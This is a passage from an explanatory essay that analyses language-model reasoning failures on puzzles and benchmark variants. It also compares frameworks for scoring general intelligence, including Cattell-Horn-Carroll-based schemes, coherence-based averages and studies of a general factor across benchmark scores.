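| Disks | Moves | Chance if 99.9% of moves are right | Chance if 99% are right |
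|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give this same formula, but they treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. They tested six models on nine puzzles. At the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. GPT-5 Pro did best at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. The most successful models differed between puzzles, which makes a single limit on reasoning unlikely, though the study also counted badly formatted answers as failures.

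The formula is still too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate wouldn't lead us to expect. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better one. They suppose that small errors in attention add up over a long task until they push the model to a wrong token. When there are two independent directions in which the errors can push, their formula for the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ reduces to

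$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The curve stays nearly flat and then drops.

To test this, they gave three models from 2025 a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and a rule that determined each move. They shuffled the labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the Apple team had found, and the curve fitted the results. It also fitted most of their other tasks, which included arithmetic and reversing lists. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many declines in accuracy. They got stronger evidence by having Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place when multiplying, which should help if the model is mixing up digits. Flash improved and beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro working from an ordinary prompt, so Flash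 could multiply better than its earlier score suggested.

Slips don't explain every failure, however. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked for one move at a time, showing the model only the strategy and the current position. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. These errors are easy to fix by asking several times and taking the most common answer. If the errors are independent, using three answers cuts an 8% error rate to about 2%.

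In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves caused almost no errors, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct these errors because the majority answer is wrong. Having the model predict several moves ahead, and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions, let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 counters on each side, up from 11 when it handled every move in isolation. Different models made errors on different moves, so the moves weren't especially hard in themselves. Because each model's errors were concentrated on a few particular moves, they aren't random slips, but they also don't show that the model can't play the game.

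### Easy questions, asked again and again

The most informative recent test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, with tasks such as counting objects, following odd formatting rules and naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Each family has one original prompt and three variants that change surface details but require the same skill. Four people tried each original without tools, typically taking about a minute, and 90.8% of their answers were correct.

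That figure slightly overstates human performance, since the researchers kept only families in which at least three of the four people had solved the original. Across all 315 candidate prompts, people got 80.3% right. The selection also puts models at a disadvantage, as with Humanity's Last Exam, because at least one model on a small panel had to fail each prompt. But 16 of the 18 models in the main results were released after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

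Each model answered every prompt six times. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{6}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 4} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{family pass\textasciicircum 4} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass\textasciicircum 4}_j.$$

Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right. Pass^4 is the chance that four answers drawn from the six for a prompt are all right. Family pass^4 is the chance that this happens for all four prompts in a family, so all 16 drawn answers must be right. This measure is so strict that a model with 23 of a family's 24 answers right has a family pass^4 of only one third, though its pass@1 is 96%.

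The top five models score 96% to 98% on pass@1 and average 85.8% on family pass^4, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a family would be right only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the errors must cluster in some families, leaving more families with none.

Errors cluster mostly on individual prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 95.6% right on a single try. If all errors were independent, it would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four tries 49% of the time. But it answers the same prompt correctly on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If errors on different prompts in a family were unrelated, the family score would therefore be $0.938^4$, or 77.4%. The actual score is 80.5%, so once we allow for repeated errors on the same prompt, failing one prompt in a family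 is only weakly related to failing the others.

Among the top 12 models, when a family of prompts had any errors, they were confined to one prompt in 61% to 85% of cases. This pattern is hard to explain by a missing general ability, since a model that couldn't count should fail most of the counting prompts in a family. Kelly and colleagues also note that the top models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries, but that is weaker evidence because a lucky guess might be enough.

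Still, some of the failures were consistent. About half the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined. So small changes can still make good models fail, as they did in GSM-Symbolic. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all answers, but most of the prompts had no famous version that a model could have solved by mistake.

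### Text, pictures and extra reasoning

An AI judge attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and a second judge put the share at 72%. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 with text-only prompts, and 64% to 89% with prompts that included images.

Extra reasoning also affected the two kinds of task differently. The table gives family pass^4 at each model's low and highest tested reasoning settings.

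| Model | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% to 98.3% | 83.7% to 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% to 97.5% | 66.8% to 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% to 83.3% | 58.3% to 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% to 97.5% | 81.8% to 77.3% |

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's and Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on symbolic tasks disappeared when the models reasoned for longer, so they had the ability but had been reasoning too briefly to use it consistently. The 18 models also had 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the response reached the correct result before giving a different final answer.

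More reasoning did little to improve performance on visual problems, which suggests that the model often misreads the image to begin with. The later section on images discusses why. Someone who misreads a map can reason perfectly and still take the wrong road. These failures count against a model's general intelligence if that includes vision, but they are weak evidence against its ability to reason from text.

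### Human errors on the same tasks

Different tasks are hard for people and models. Among the broad categories, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%. Model accuracy ranged from 83% on vision to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. The human figures include candidate prompts that the researchers later dropped, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

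Many of the human errors resemble the errors critics cite against models. One question was about a made-up event, and three of the four people who tried it answered with a real treaty. Another asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four left one out or put in an extra one. Nobody would infer that these people can't read or reason. By the same standard, a few percent of errors on easy text questions can't show that a model doesn't reason.

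The comparison leaves out consistency, since each person saw a prompt only once and the researchers didn't test people on the variants. If a person got 90.8% of answers right and their errors were independent, they would get four prompts in a row right 68% of the time and sixteen in a row 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the actual rates could be much higher. People also tend to know which tasks they find tedious and double-check those answers. It is harder to know when to check a model, because it may always get three versions of a question right and always get the fourth wrong.

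## How much of general intelligence is textual reasoning, on the main accounts?

The most detailed scoring scheme for AGI gives a maximum of 100 points to a system that matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult. A system that could only read and write, and that forgot everything between sessions, could earn about 50 points. Reasoning in the strict sense would account for about 20 of those 50. Other ways of scoring the same system give results from zero to nearly 60. The scores differ because the methods differ in what they count and how they add it up, so people who agree about what models can do may still disagree about how general they are.

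### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Several of these schemes draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges human intelligence in three layers. The top layer is general intelligence, or the g factor. The second consists of broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, stored knowledge, memory and visual processing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a pattern or remembering which name goes with which face.

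Psychologists arrived at these groupings through factor analysis. They give many tests to many people and see which scores rise and fall together. People who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, for example, while vocabulary is a weaker guide to how well someone can picture a rotated shape. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. In the simplest case, a person's score on test $j$ is

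$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where $f$ is the person's level of the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_j$ is everything else. If all the scores are on a standard scale, two tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The full theory has many factors, and the broad abilities are themselves correlated, which is the reason for putting g above them.

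Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite its critics. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one are based on it, explicitly or implicitly.

Textual reasoning isn't one of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Reading and writing fall under one broad ability, solving unfamiliar problems under another, and mathematical knowledge under a third. Someone who works through a logic puzzle on paper uses at least the first two. Any estimate of how much of intelligence is textual reasoning therefore has to combine parts of several broad abilities.

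### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They adapt ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and make each worth 10 points. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

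Their scheme is a list of tasks, with examples and suggested pass marks, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, although two graders may disagree. The table shows some of the tasks, with the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in school exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
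| Reading and writing | Write an essay; find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra and university calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern; work out what someone else believes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a short list; answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days after reading it | 0 | 0 |
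| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a blurred photo; find a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise; pick the higher note | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text, compare numbers and move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The reasoning tests cover induction as well as the deduction puzzles of LogiQA. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes to find the missing one. They have two private sets of these problems, each with a picture version and a verbal version. A system gets no marks if it does worse than the average person and full marks if it reaches the 90th percentile. Another point depends on a card-sorting test in which the solver is told only "right"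 or "wrong" and must discover an unstated rule, then notice when it changes without warning.

A model can score zero on a task and still have some ability at it, because many of the points are all-or-nothing. The single point for planning, for example, requires at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, so a model that scored 85% on both would get the same zero as one that scored 5%. GPT-4 got zero for reasoning because it fell short of every pass mark. The zeros for storage are closer to showing a complete lack of the ability. Those tests require the model to recall something in a new session, without external tools, after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, and neither model could do so to any appreciable degree.

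These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although several generations of stronger models had come out.

### The most a text-only system could score

Hendrycks and colleagues' rules can be used to calculate roughly how much of general intelligence a system could achieve through text alone, though the researchers don't do this themselves. Suppose a system does everything that text allows perfectly, but can't take in or produce pictures or sound and remembers nothing between sessions.

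It gets 10 points for reading and writing and 10 for mathematics, though a grader who insisted on geometry problems with drawings might take off one or two. It gets 9 for general knowledge, because the tenth point involves recognising famous faces and songs. It gets 8 for reasoning, because two of the four points for induction are for the picture version of the matrices. Text accounts for 2 of the 10 points for working memory. Retrieval gives 8, since the other two points are for naming objects in a slideshow and sketching designs. For speed, a cautious figure is the 3 points that both GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned for reading, writing and arithmetic. Storage, vision and hearing give nothing. In the order of the table, the total is

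$$9 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 2 + 0 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 50.$$

The figure for speed could be higher. Nine of the ten speed tests have examples that use only text, such as finding the one letter that differs between two strings. A system quick enough to pass all nine would reach 56. A lasting memory would also help, because about six of the ten storage points can come from text alone, through tasks such as retelling a story, repeating a phone number and sticking to a user's preferred style a week later.

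GPT-5 was already close to this ceiling. If its partial marks for culture and induction were for the text parts, it had 45 of the 50 points, losing 4 for making up facts and 1 for card sorting. Perfecting its text skills would have raised its total only from 57 to 62, or to 68 if it had also become faster at every text task. Most of the points it lacked were in memory, vision and hearing.

The 50 points cover everything a system can do with text, and much of that isn't reasoning. Knowing who attended the Congress of Vienna is recall, and so is listing palindromes. If we count only the 8 points for reasoning, the 10 for mathematics and the 3 for reading comprehension, textual reasoning is worth about 21 points. Even that is too high, because some of the mathematics is remembered technique. But it would be odd to exclude all the knowledge that reasoning works on, so a fair answer is somewhere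 between 21 and 50.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's first framework for general intelligence, Levels of AGI (2023), treats intelligence as a matter of degree and grades systems by how they compare with people across a range of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues replace that framework's vaguer requirement that a system handle "a wide range" of tasks.

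Burnell and colleagues have since written DeepMind's own list. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing an error. Executive functions direct behaviour towards a goal, for instance by suppressing a habit that would interfere. The list also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

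Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and a large sample of adults the same tests under the same conditions. The adults would represent the general population, except that all would have finished secondary school. A system that outscored 730 out of 1,000 adults on reasoning would be at the 73rd percentile for that faculty. The result would be ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no total score. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness, and expect a system above the median in all ten to do well in many real situations.

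Most of the adults in the sample would fall short of that second standard, because they would show a "significant weakness" in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, would be above the median in all of them. In people they are positively correlated, so the true share must be larger, but it is still well under half.

This list also splits up textual reasoning, placing taking in text under perception, writing it under generation, and drawing the conclusion under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues consider text perception, the sense that models have and people lack, an easier form of reading because the system doesn't first have to pick out letters and words from an image. They include it because so much of modern life depends on text and because models have done so much with it. They divide it into a lower level, telling symbols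 and words apart, where models have been weak, and a higher level, understanding language and code, where models are strong.

It isn't clear how a text-only system would score on perception as a whole. Burnell and colleagues write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. They want visual and auditory tests in the profile, but leave open how to combine these with text into one perception score. If the three count equally, a system that can't see or hear will fall below the human median however well it reads. It might reach the median if the grader leaves out the senses it lacks.

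No real model has a profile yet. The paper's examples are imaginary systems, because there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The earlier scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues has produced scores, but Burnell and colleagues criticise it and other earlier schemes for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. The criticism seems fair, since most of the pass marks in the Hendrycks scheme come from existing benchmarks, each with its own human comparison group or none.

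### Where the borders fall

The two lists cover much of the same ground but divide it differently.

| Skill | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Part of reasoning (1 point) | Executive functions |
| Working out what others believe | Part of reasoning (2 points) | Social cognition |
| Working memory | Separate ability (10 points) | Executive functions |
| Mathematics | Separate ability (10 points) | Reasoning and problem solving |
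| Factual knowledge | Separate ability (10 points) | Memory |
| Speed | Separate ability (10 points) | Measured, but outside the ten |
| Judging one's own confidence | No separate ability | Metacognition |

These category boundaries affect the verdict, because a weakness matters less when it shares a category with several strengths. On the first list, a model that reasons perfectly but can't plan would lose one point in a hundred and still score 9 out of 10 for reasoning. On the second, its reasoning would be perfect, but its executive functions might fall below the human median, which counts as a significant weakness in the whole system.

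Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, not just on how the system thinks. They would still measure speed, because a self-driving car that identifies a hazard correctly but too late is no use.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up a third list to help governments compare AI with human abilities. Six of its nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (together with metacognition), and memory (together with knowledge and learning). The other three cover vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator has five levels, from what AI solved long ago (level 1) to replicating every aspect of the human ability (level 5). A system that handles only text could make no progress on vision or manipulation and very little on robotic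 intelligence, so about a third of the list is out of reach. Unlike the other two lists, this one includes manual skills, because the OECD wants to cover the full range of abilities people use at work. The OECD acknowledges that the higher levels often lack good benchmarks. Another OECD paper uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to the mix of abilities each occupation requires.

All three lists treat general intelligence as a collection of abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, no list of existing skills could establish how much of general intelligence is textual reasoning.

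### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so a system can make up for having no memory by excelling at mathematics. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, because its weakest essential area limits the whole system.

Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. If $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ are the ten scores as percentages, then

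$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At $p = 0$, where the formula needs a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system with just two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18. The coherence-based score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

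$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

Fourati applied this to the published profiles, using an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based score | 7 | 24 |

By this measure GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI rather than more than half, but almost all of the difference comes from its zero for long-term storage. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on that number. For the profile that gives GPT-5 a total of 57, the geometric mean is 15 if the zero is replaced with 0.0001%, 24 with 0.01% and 39 with 1%, although no memory test could tell those three levels apart.

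Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 60, its geometric mean 54 and its harmonic mean 49, which are fairly close. The measure therefore mostly detects zeros. In this scheme a zero can mean a near miss as well as a complete absence of the ability, which may make the measure less useful.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%. GPT-5's score of 24 on the stricter measure is closer to those results than 58 is. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by accident, and the puzzles don't test whether a model can transcribe speech or remember what happened last week.

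If every ability is essential, a blind adult, who would score zero for visual processing, would also score zero for general intelligence under a strict geometric mean. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that strengths can sometimes make up for a missing ability, or explain why vision is optional and memory isn't. Memory may be different because the forgetful clerk described earlier can't learn the job, whereas a blind clerk can. But that argument is specific to memory, and the formula treats all ten abilities alike. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the whole curve of $M_p$.

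A third rule comes from Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by people in psychology experiments, and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. LAPITHS, named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth, is a framework for judging such claims. One part of it measures generality:

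$$G = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q + r + v + l}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\,m,$$

where $q$, $r$, $v$ and $l$ are scores from 0 to 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language, and $m$ is the score for sensing and moving. Centaur handles only text, so it gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language and 0 for the other two. Its generality is 0.375. If all five areas counted equally, it would be 0.6.

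Da Pelo and colleagues give half the weight to sensing and moving because they think evidence from psychology and neuroscience shows that the body is central to human thought. They drew their areas from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used for a scheme that doesn't include movement. The theory lists human abilities but doesn't determine how much each should count in a machine. Their formula also has a different purpose, since it contributes a quarter of a score for how plausible a system is as a model of human thinking. Centaur gets 0.42 on that score, but a system could do badly on it and still be generally intelligent in its own way.

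For the text-only system described earlier, the arithmetic mean is 50%, the strict geometric mean is zero, and the LAPITHS formula gives at most 37.5%.

### Tests made for people

Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly all adults can tell a cup from a plate, so a test of this would produce no differences to analyze. A theory drawn from human differences might therefore leave out abilities that machines can lack. It might also include tests that mean little for a machine, such as repeating seven digits, which tests a person's working memory but reveals almost nothing about a model whose context window holds a million tokens.

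Human test scores are useful mainly for what they predict. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices, for example, will probably do well on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI. They treat the matrices as a direct measure of one kind of reasoning rather than a guide to overall intelligence, and they give reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. This is a reasonable defence of the equal weights, but a less convincing one of the list of abilities, which is based on correlations found in people.

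Burnell and colleagues make a more modest claim, calling their list of faculties a starting point. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities with no human counterpart. They also say researchers still have to find out how weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance.

Da Pelo and colleagues have a different worry, which they call the ascription fallacy: inferring that a system works like a human mind because it produces the same results. They had five general-purpose models predict people's choices in a game where a player chooses a rocket, lands on one of two planets, and chooses an alien who may have treasure. These models lacked Centaur's special training but could look up information about the game's rewards. On a scale where tossing a coin scores 0.69 and lower is better, Centaur scored 0.51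 and the others between 0.54 and 0.58.

The researchers conclude that a model can fit human behaviour well when there is no reason to believe it thinks like a human. Their own control experiment complicates this. When they removed the information about rewards on the current turn, two of the models fell to 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing, so most of those models' success came from what they had looked up. This shows that a good match can have a mundane cause, but not that Centaur's match had the same one. In any case, the objection has little force against the two ten-part schemes, which assess what a system can do regardless of how it does it.

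Equal weights are also less neutral than they look. Within their ten abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points for transcribing speech and 3 for having a natural and responsive voice, but only 2 for deduction. They say that any total needs weights, that equal ones favour breadth, and that other choices could be reasonable.

Other choices of abilities and weights would change the text-only system's score much more than GPT-5's. If we drop speed and hearing, the text-only system has 47 of the remaining 80 points, or 59%, and GPT-5 has 60%. If we instead count vision and hearing double, the text-only system falls to 42%, but GPT-5 only to 56%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores as well as the total, because a system could score 90% overall and still be seriously impaired by having no lasting memory.

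## Does skill at text tasks predict skill at everything else?

Language models that do well on one text benchmark usually do well on others, and their scores across benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's do. If text scores also predicted skill at vision, memory and action, a text test could stand in for tests of all of them, and the weight a scoring scheme gives each ability would matter less. But most of the evidence comes from text tests, and the few studies that include other tasks suggest a weaker correlation.

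### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, the g factor, affects all the scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the typical correlation between two such tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

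Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, can estimate such an ability from test scores. Many studies of models use a close relative, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between test-takers. If every pair among $k$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the tests get equal weights, and this sum, called the first component, captures a share

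$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of all the variation in scores. Ten unrelated tests give 10%, which is one test's worth, while ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55%. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates the well-established statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity causes it. The pattern could also arise because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which are shared between tests. Or abilities could help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. The cause hardly matters for predicting people's scores. General factors from two independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

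### How size alone can produce a general factor

Suppose eight invented models, four small and four large, take tests of factual knowledge, algebra and translation.

| Model | Size | Facts | Algebra | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| B | Small | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| C | Small | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| D | Small | 25 | 15 | 45 |
| E | Large | 75 | 65 | 85 |
| F | Large | 75 | 55 | 75 |
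| G | Large | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| H | Large | 65 | 55 | 85 |

Among models of the same size, a model's score on one test does not predict its score on another. The two small models that score 35 on facts average 20 on algebra, and so do the two that score 25 on facts. But the large models average 40 points more on every test, so the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.94 across all eight models. By the formula above, the first component captures 96% of the variation across all eight models but only 33% among the small models, which is the lowest possible share with three tests.

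The general factor is a fair summary of these eight models, since scores on all three tests rise with size, but it doesn't show that the tests share a skill. If a company trained model D to do better at algebra, it couldn't conclude from the 96% that translations would improve too. Release date can have the same effect as size, because newer models tend to be better at everything.

### Early studies of language models

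Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of each other, so the researchers cut the list to 591. Their 12 tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, common sense, and knowledge of fields such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions correlated with it most strongly. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

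These correlations are higher than in people partly because many of the tests were long, which reduced the effect of luck. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, though even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales for people have average correlations of only 0.55 to 0.60. Model size explains some of the pattern. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so a straight-line relationship with size would account for about 29% of the differences between models, which is a large share but much smaller than in the invented example.

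The two researchers called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. On the view they discuss, intelligence involves handling new problems. A model may instead do well because its training covered the material, in which case its score would reflect achievement, like a well-prepared student's. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts, with no chance to prepare for those particular tests. Correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations, because either broader training or better reasoning could raise all 12 scores together.

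*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same first author as the DeepMind framework, analysed 29 models on 27 text tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, such as solving maths problems; and core language modelling, the ability to predict the next token. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling.

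Models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability can't easily explain this pattern. However, the sample was too small to establish how many factors there are, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second statistical method produced similar groups. Both studies are dated, since they predate reasoning models and their best models were far weaker than today's.

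### Newer models and benchmarks

Epoch AI has since compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch warns that results spanning many years tend to raise these figures, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

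Krakauer tried to remove the effect of newer models outscoring older ones. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, the first component, or general factor, captured 90% of the variation among 19 models. After Krakauer subtracted the score that a straight-line trend would predict from each model's release date, it still captured 77%. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor, and a model that scores well for its age on one of these benchmarks tends to score well for its age on the others.

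Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised, but the evidence is weak. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give about 60%. Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor from the five-benchmark data, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic, because when five tests contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to around −0.25.

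Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides somewhat better evidence of specialisation. The first component explained about half the variation in its data. Models scored high on a second component, which was much weaker and of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

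Epoch uses this to weigh two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and models improve across the board because customers want many skills and companies pay to develop them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Its later Fable 5 led on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but that fits either view, because a general ability may have risen or Anthropic may have worked on mathematics.

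A harder test of the general factor is to predict results on a benchmark that wasn't used to estimate it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the data it was estimated from. But *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) estimated two general factors for each system from its results on other benchmarks, and these explained only 22% of the differences between systems on new benchmarks. Factors from Epoch's larger table of results explained 39%. Such factors are useful for rough forecasts, but they predict new results much less well than the high percentages from factor analysis suggest.

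### General ability scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, choose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from correlations. Eleven of their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o used written guidelines with examples to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

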